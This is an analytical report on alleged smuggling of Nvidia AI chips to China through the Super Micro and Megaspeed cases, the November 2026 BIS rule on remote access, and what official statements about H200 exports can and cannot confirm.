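The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. An unnamed company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", ordered the servers and claimed to be their end user. Many of them went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repackaged them and sent them on to China, although nobody involved had a license to export them there.

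US export records could have shown the first part of the journey accurately. But if the alleged paperwork named Company-1 as the end user, an official comparing the records would have found them consistent, because they all repeated the same false claim.

Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that at least $510 million worth of these, about 20%, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports sometimes confuse the two figures. Prosecutors describe the total diversion as massive, but they give a dollar figure only for those weeks.

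In the same case, prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers in place of smuggled ones, including during an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and later reused some to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. The server counts could have matched the invoices even if all the working servers were already in China.

The Justice Department has not explained what first led investigators to the scheme. Its evidence includes encrypted messages and surveillance footage of Sun and another broker preparing the dummies. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), a copy of an AP report, Super Micro's compliance staff had raised concerns about suspicious purchases, and Liaw allegedly pressed them to "speed up their compliance review". If so, the staff noticed a problem that the shipping documents had hidden.

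On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. The charges against him carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Sun pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. The Justice Department considers Chang and Shao fugitives. Super Micro says it is cooperating and that the alleged conduct violated its policies.

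### Megaspeed

The new indictment connects the Super Micro case to Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. Prosecutors accuse the defendants of diverting servers "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

People have accused Megaspeed of renting out chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, which may have been legal at the time, and of helping to send chips to China, which would have been illegal.

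The New York Times was the first to accuse Megaspeed. It reported that the company used a Malaysian subsidiary to buy nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank. Megaspeed had installed the chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to be serving Chinese clients remotely. Later reports put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The larger figure may cover a longer period or include orders that Nvidia never filled, and neither figure is an estimate of how much went to China.

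Nvidia told CNBC in October 2025 that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and found "a small commercial cloud" operating within US rules. Megaspeed bought nearly $2 billion worth of chips, so its business is hard to describe as small. Inspectors on a site visit can also find missing chips more easily than they can identify remote customers, so even a thorough visit could not have settled the Times' main claim.

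By then, Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) gives this timeline:

- **2024.** The Commerce Department opens an investigation after its monitoring finds suspicious activity.
- **May 2025.** Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025.** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check at the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang.
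- **After the check.** The Justice Department takes over the lead in the criminal investigation.

The joint statement does not give the result of the end-use check. The request to Nvidia suggests that the government could not determine from its own shipping data what Megaspeed had bought, particularly through intermediaries.

The handover is also disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in. The government's timeline does not mention a lawyer. Both accounts could be accurate, since Commerce might have stopped its own work and passed the case on. House Democrats asked the department to provide, by December 1, records that could show what happened.

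Prosecutors made the second accusation, of physical diversion, in the December indictment. They wrote that Megaspeed presents itself as a lawful cloud business but also "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology to China, Gulf News reports. Liaw allegedly told a broker to use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026). Shao allegedly helped finance purchases and coordinate shipments to China.

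If that is right, some records would have listed a Japanese buyer, and a search for Megaspeed's name would have missed the sale. Nvidia's "no sell" list would also have missed orders that somebody else placed for Megaspeed. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia added Megaspeed to the list, Liaw allegedly texted Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" The published accounts don't make clear whether those servers were for Megaspeed.

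Neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is a defendant in the American case. The indictment refers to an "Owner-1" who appears to match Alice Huang's description, but does not accuse her of wrongdoing. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal investigation. Jensen Huang told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, but he promised to look further.

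Singapore's investigators have not charged Megaspeed either. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that they found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made inaccurate declarations about server purchases. But they said they had received little of the information they requested about Super Micro in 2025, so their finding does not exonerate her. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

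### How many chips have smugglers moved?

According to the joint statement, 17 defendants have been charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving "billions of dollars' worth" of goods. The table gives rough estimates of the number of chips in the largest cases. It assumes eight chips per server and a price of $300,000 per server, except for Hao Global, where it uses the price from the Lenovo order.

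| Case | Published figure | What it measures | Legal status, December 8, 2026 | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia | 917 servers | Sales to two companies in Singapore | Charges | 7,300 |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million | Exports and attempted exports | Guilty pleas | 6,900 |
| Super Micro | At least $510 million | Alleged diversion to China over a few weeks | One guilty plea, three defendants not tried | 13,600 |
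| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion | All purchases by Company-1 | Same case | 67,000 |
| Megaspeed | More than 1,000 servers | Alleged purchases through a Japanese company | Allegation in the Super Micro case | 8,000 |

Only the Aperia, Hao Global and $510 million figures are reasonably safe to add together, and they come to about 28,000 chips. Adding the other figures could count some servers twice. The total is also uncertain because some of Hsu's exports failed, Aperia's servers may not have gone to China, and Blackwell servers cost more than the assumed price.

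Court cases also include only the smugglers whom investigators caught, so any estimate of total smuggling depends on assumptions about undetected deals. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published one such estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Using public information such as news reports of smuggling, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

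The top of that range is dozens of times the bottom, so the central figure should not be quoted alone. The Super Micro case makes the lowest estimates harder to believe but doesn't rule them out. If Company-1 sent most of its purchases to China, that one buyer could account for tens of thousands of chips over two years.

In July 2025, the Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people involved in the trade. It concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. This figure is a minimum for one short period, based on documents that reporters happened to obtain, so multiplying it by four would not give a sound annual total.

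Nvidia objected that building data centers from smuggled products is "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because the company provides service and support only for authorized products. This is a good reason to think smuggled chips are less useful than licensed ones, but weak evidence that few are smuggled, since buyers may accept poor support if they cannot get the chips any other way. The threefold rise in unofficial H200 server prices suggests that many buyers do.

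### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to diversion and remote access with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

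The rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS decided that the risk of diversion in these countries was unacceptable. Three of these countries appear in the cases above, either as stops on the route or as locations of the data centers.

The license requirement for the five countries exempts companies headquartered in the United States and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American. An American cloud company can therefore send chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. The seller would need a license to send the same chips to a Malaysian cloud company.

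A separate control covers remote access anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. With an H200's TPP of 15,832, the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

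A data center can provide up to 757 H200s to these companies without crossing the threshold. These would fill about 95 eight-chip servers, and the chips alone could draw around half a megawatt. The total is less than 8% of the roughly 10,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received in mainland China.

The limit applies to the computing power that the data center provides to these customers, not to its total size. A data center with 20,000 H200s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the limit.

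BIS also adds together "linked" data centers, which share work and data over a network as a single system. Without this rule, an operator could divide a large cluster among several buildings to stay under the threshold. But if a Chinese company rented 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites, it would have 7,000 chips without any site crossing the threshold. This would be poorly suited to training one large model, which needs many chips working together. It could work well for running finished models, since separate sites can answer separate requests.

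The control continues after the sale. If a data center first serves European customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the change of use needs a license, even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, until February 17, 2027, or they may "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users, subject to conditions on reporting and due diligence.

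The rule requires licenses for some data centers in other countries but does not ban them. President Trump described a much stricter policy on November 20, when he said the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries".

### What the rule will reveal, and what depends on the exporter

BIS should soon have much better records of sales to Southeast Asia. When a chip ships directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, nobody files a US export declaration. An exporter that now needs a license for that sale must tell BIS the buyer, quantity and intended use in advance. For American-owned data centers, the exporter will send BIS reports instead. Existing operators that apply before the February deadline will also tell BIS how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies, which shipping records don't show.

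These are records for officials, not for the public, and like the licenses for China, the new licenses won't show what arrived.

The remote-access control depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the sale. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. But a seller that asks the right questions may still not know that it needs a license if the customer lies convincingly.

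Most of the cases above began with a lie of that kind. Company-1 allegedly claimed to be the end user of servers that it was sending to China, and Aperia's executives allegedly made the same claim about Aperia's servers. Under the new rule, a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore would have to convince BIS as well as the server maker that it was the end user. BIS could check the claim with a visit before approval, but it rarely makes one. An operator can also tell the truth when it buys the chips and take on Chinese customers a year later. The duty to apply for a license would then fall mainly on the operator, and BIS might not learn of the change unless the operator reported it, an inspector found it in the customer records or somebody sent in a tip.

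## What can official statements about chip exports confirm?

An official statement can confirm only what the speaker has records of, up to the date of those records. Most public statements about the licensed H200s concern approvals or Nvidia's sales in dollars. As of December 8, 2026, neither the Commerce Department nor Nvidia had published the number of H200s shipped to China, or the number delivered or installed there.

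### Six questions to ask

These questions help establish how much a statement confirms:

1. Which stage does it describe? "Approved", "sold", "shipped" and "received" are different events, and a company may record a sale before or after the buyer has the chips.
2. What date does it apply to? Someone speaking in November may be using records from May.
3. Which goods does it cover? "H200s" leaves out AMD's MI325X, while "AI chips" may include weaker products that need no license.
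4. Which territory does it cover? "China" includes Hong Kong under US export rules, but a Chinese customs officer may mean only the mainland.
5. Which records can the speaker see? The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can search export declarations, Nvidia can count its own sales, and members of Congress mostly depend on what others give them.
6. Is the speaker reporting a count or a lack of evidence? "We shipped none" is a much stronger claim than "we know of none".

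### Kessler's July testimony

On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place", Quaggin reports.

Kessler was describing exports, so he did not confirm that any buyer had received a chip. The phrase "against licenses" excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. "Equivalents" presumably includes the MI325X, which would make his statement the best public evidence that AMD had shipped few chips or none by July.

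Kessler described "very few shipments" and added, "Very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial." The added detail matters because one shipment can contain thousands of chips. Reuters quoted another sentence from the hearing: "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne). Both quotes indicate that exports had begun and that Kessler considered the number small.

He did not say how small. If Nvidia had shipped 20,000 chips, an official could honestly call that trivial, because it would be about 2% of the nearly 880,000 that BIS had approved by May. But 20,000 H200s would fill 2,500 servers, and a Chinese AI developer that received them probably would not consider that trivial.

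Nvidia's revenue gives a rough upper limit on the number of H200 chips shipped. The company earned less than $890 million from H200 shipments in the quarter that ended 12 days after the hearing. At $38,000 per chip, the older of the two unofficial prices, that revenue would equal about 23,000 chips. The limit would be higher if Nvidia charged less or had shipped chips it had not yet sold.

Kessler was well placed to know, because BIS can compare export declarations with licenses. He also had a reason to stress how few chips had left, since lawmakers at the hearing were attacking the approvals. Nvidia's later revenue figures support his statement.

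In the sentences quoted above, Kessler mentioned neither purchases nor deliveries, but some accounts of his testimony did. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, reported that Kessler had confirmed Chinese firms "had purchased" an undisclosed number of H200s. Quaggin called the shipments "the first deliveries".

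Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why BIS guidance said Chinese companies could keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips if they had obtained them through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies that had the chips without a license should report the violation themselves. His answer was conditional, which makes it easy to misread. He neither confirmed nor denied that any company had such chips.

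### Nvidia's and AMD's statements in November

On November 17, Colette Kress said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Her statement is strong evidence of sales, because executives can face legal action for misleading investors about revenue. But Kress did not say how many chips Nvidia had sold, how many were H200s, or whether the chips had reached the mainland.

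Kress also said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" these products to China, according to a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan. That statement covers only Nvidia's own shipments. If hundreds of thousands of H200s really were in Hong Kong, their owners could still move them to the mainland, so deliveries there could rise even after Nvidia stopped exporting.

Two days later, Nvidia told the Washington Examiner that its shipments "under the H200 program" were "limited", lawful and authorized by BIS, according to Inquisitr. The phrase "under the H200 program" restricts the claim to licensed sales, so it does not cover Nvidia chips that others smuggled. BIS could easily check whether it had authorized the shipments. Establishing that they were lawful would be harder, because that also depends on whether Nvidia met the license conditions and gave BIS accurate information.

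"Limited" has no clear meaning here. Nvidia could use the word for 20,000 chips or 200,000.

AMD said only that it "complies with applicable U.S. export control laws and regulations". That could be true whether AMD had shipped all its approved chips or none.

### The committee's totals

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's November total of more than 879,000 approved chips is the most reliable public number because it comes from licensing records, but it covers approvals only up to May 11. CNA reported that the US had "approved shipments" of AI chips, which is accurate, but a hurried reader could think the chips had shipped.

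The total may also leave out some buyers. On July 14, Reuters reported that a unit of the Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other firms were among the latest to receive approval for Nvidia and AMD chips. If BIS approved them after May 11, their chips are not in the committee's total.

The committee also said Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts", meaning Maginfra and New Matrix. In December, it released a sworn interview with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of the interview, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026), Kessler and Teter shared draft security conditions with Chinese companies, which proposed changes and asked to add Maginfra and New Matrix as server makers.

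Both descriptions can be right, since Nvidia filed the applications and its customers may have chosen the two firms. If the request also reached Kessler, BIS had a good opportunity to check the firms before approving them. The summary gives some background to Nvidia's claim that the approvals came with "strict conditions". Outsiders would need to compare the drafts with the final licenses to see whether the buyers had weakened those conditions.

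### Chinese government replies

The Chinese government has said very little in public about H200 imports, and its agencies did not answer Reuters' questions. This silence does not confirm or rule out imports.

Chinese regulators publicly summoned Nvidia in July 2025, which confirms that they were questioning the company about the H20. The summons did not ban imports, and it does not establish the regulators' later policy on the H200.

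The evidence for limits on H200 imports comes mainly from unnamed people. Inquisitr reports that Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, also attributed the low sales to Beijing. He may have been relying on the same news accounts.

Even an official Chinese denial that the H200 is banned might not show that companies are free to buy it. The denial could be true while regulators were privately telling companies not to buy the chip.

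### Claims of no evidence

In May 2025, Jensen Huang said he saw no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China, as Droulers (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*. Prosecutors now allege that at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China in the few weeks before his statement. Huang may not have known about them, and a sincere statement like his can still be a poor guide to what happened.

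How much weight it deserves depends on how likely the speaker was to find diversion if there was any. Let *p* be the probability of diversion before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would detect it. If the search finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the probability of diversion becomes:

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose *p*, the probability of diversion before a search, is 50%. If the search would detect diversion 90% of the time and finds none, the probability falls to about 9%. If it would detect diversion only 10% of the time, finding none lowers the probability only to about 47%.

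Nvidia's search for problems at Megaspeed seems to have been fairly weak. According to the chairmen's summary, Teter put Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no-sell" list after it refused to let Nvidia check its Malaysian facilities. Teter also did not know whether even 50 missing Blackwell chips would have raised an alarm at Nvidia. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Given how limited Nvidia's search seems to have been, his statement is weak evidence that Megaspeed did not smuggle them.

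The same reasoning applies to Nvidia's October 2025 statement that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and found a small cloud business. The visits were evidence about those sites but not about the ones Nvidia couldn't enter.

### Sworn testimony in December

On December 1, after Nvidia had reinstated Huang as chief executive, two House committees questioned him under oath for more than 11 hours. Huang declined to repeat his earlier denials of smuggling and eventually acknowledged evidence of it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* contrasts this testimony with his earlier remarks.

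Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. This is an important change of position, but the quoted remark doesn't include a quantity, a date or a route. Mollman reports that Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly diverted any technology.

What the government had told Nvidia matters because of the word "knowingly." *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show this. Huang's own messages may be less helpful because, according to the chairmen's summary, he routinely deletes them.

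Huang did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Nvidia's sales records should show the number for direct sales, and Teter confirmed that the company can see who its server makers' customers are. Huang's answer does not suggest that the number was small or that nobody at Nvidia knew it.

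The committee counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". Some questions were about Huang's private life, so these totals are a poor measure of what he knew about chips.

The Commerce and Justice Departments said in their joint statement that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. Teter said under oath that it happened in October 2025. He ordered the listing, so he should know the date, but he was also defending his company's conduct. Nvidia may have stopped some sales in June and made the decision formal in October.

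The four months matter because investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May. In July, Yih-Shyan Liaw of Super Micro allegedly texted an associate about ordering 256 servers. If Teter is right, Megaspeed was not yet on the list. The dated entry in Nvidia's system would show whether it was.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not yet testified on these matters as of December 8. The Senate Banking Committee set a sworn, transcribed interview for December 17 after its chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel Lutnick to appear, according to *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senators want to know why the Commerce Department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed and whether Nvidia influenced investigators, according to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026).

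An interviewer could spend the whole interview on those questions without getting a figure for the H200 program. A more useful question would be, "How many H200s did exporters declare for mainland China and Hong Kong under BIS licenses through November 30?" It specifies the stage, goods, territory and date, and Lutnick's department has the records to answer it.

### What would settle each statement

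| Statement | What it confirms | What it leaves open | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, July 2026: "very few shipments against licenses" | Licensed exports had begun, and he considered them small | The number of chips, and whether buyers had them | Export declarations matched to licenses, with packing lists |
| Kress, November 2026: $2.4 billion in sales | Nvidia's revenue from licensed Hopper products in one quarter | The number and model of chips, and where they were | Nvidia's invoices and delivery receipts |
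| Kress, November 2026: "no longer shipping" | Nvidia said its own licensed shipments had stopped | The reason, and whether chips in Hong Kong were still moving | Nvidia's internal decisions, and mainland import entries |
| Nvidia, November 2026: its H200 shipments were legal | Nvidia's position on its licensed sales | The quantity, and whether it met every condition | The licenses, their conditions and compliance reports |
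| AMD, November 2026: it complies with export law | AMD's general position | Whether it had shipped any MI325Xs | AMD's export declarations |
| House committee, November 2026: more than 879,000 chips approved | Approvals up to May 11 | Later approvals and shipments | Current BIS licensing records and export declarations |
| Chinese agencies: no reply on H200 imports | Nothing about the policy | Whether limits exist, and how many chips got in | Import permits and customs entries |
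| Huang, May 2025: no evidence of diversion | What Huang said he had seen | Whether diversion was happening, and how hard Nvidia had looked | Nvidia's compliance files, and evidence from investigations |
| Huang, December 2026: computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled | Huang now accepts that smuggling happens | The quantity, the routes and the people responsible | Serial numbers, payment records and court evidence |

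### Why officials give few numbers

Most of the US government records in the last column are confidential. The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to withhold license applications, licenses and related information from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The same protection covers evidence from BIS investigations. Kessler therefore could not have read out a list of shipments to Tencent on his own authority, but Lutnick, as Secretary, has the power to release one.

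The government can often keep individual companies' figures confidential by publishing only totals. This works badly for the H200 because only Nvidia makes it, so a national total would reveal much of Nvidia's business. Adding AMD's MI325X to the total would not help much. If Nvidia and AMD were the only exporters, each could subtract its own shipments to find the other's. Kessler may have avoided giving a number for this reason, though he doesn't explain why in his quoted remarks.

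Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. AMD could use Nvidia's customer list, quantities and prices to work out which buyers still need chips and how much to charge them. But those details lose commercial value as they age, and Nvidia has already disclosed its licensed sales for a whole quarter to investors.

Officials also avoid discussing open investigations, since a suspect who learns of one can move chips or destroy records. The Megaspeed case shows that this concern is realistic. According to the chairmen's summary, Teter talked to Kessler about Megaspeed to learn more about the investigation, and later told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS. The risk of tipping off a suspect is a strong reason not to reveal which buyers are under investigation, but a much weaker reason not to publish how many H200s have left the country.

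### How Congress can publish license records

The Export Control Reform Act does not let the Commerce Department keep license information from Congress. The department must give it to a committee responsible for export controls if the chair or senior minority member asks. At the July hearing, Kessler said the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. The tables the committee published in November may have come from that list.

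A committee may publish confidential license information only if the full committee first decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Inquisitr reports that members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release the records on November 19. The committee's announcement describes the release as Brian Mast exercising his authority as chairman, although the power belongs to the full committee.

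The Commerce Department does not have to agree to such a release. This makes the exception a useful check on the department, but it also lets politicians choose which records to publish and when. A BIS spokesperson pointed out that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. A release may therefore leave out some of what the committee received.

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress within weeks, so they will chair the committees that can request newer records and vote to publish them.

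### Should the government publish regular figures?

Publishing license records can hurt the companies involved. On the day of the November release, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3% and AMD's fell 7.7%. The Nasdaq index also fell 2.2%, so the release was probably not the only cause. A company that expects BIS to publish its plans may also tell the bureau less about its customers, and BIS relies heavily on what applicants tell it.

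Secrecy makes mistakes hard to correct. Chris McGuire counted chips approved for export as chips sent to China, and two anonymous sources gave a stockpile figure of 600,000 that is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. BIS could have cleared up much of the confusion by publishing one table of licensed exports.

A reasonable compromise would be for BIS to publish quarterly totals for each chip model, three months late, listing approved and exported chips separately. It could leave out prices and buyers. Nvidia and AMD would lose some privacy, but the totals would come out after Nvidia had reported its revenue for the same quarter. The law already lets the Secretary do this if he finds it is in the national interest.

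Naming the buyers is a harder choice. Reporters needed New Matrix's name to look into the company and find an empty office. But a published list would also show competitors who was buying, and it could lead the Chinese government to pressure Chinese companies to stop buying. BIS could reduce the harm by waiting a year before releasing names, but by then any missing chips would be much harder to find.

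Quarterly export totals would not show how many chips had reached their buyers. BIS would also need to require delivery reports as a license condition and publish the delivery totals.
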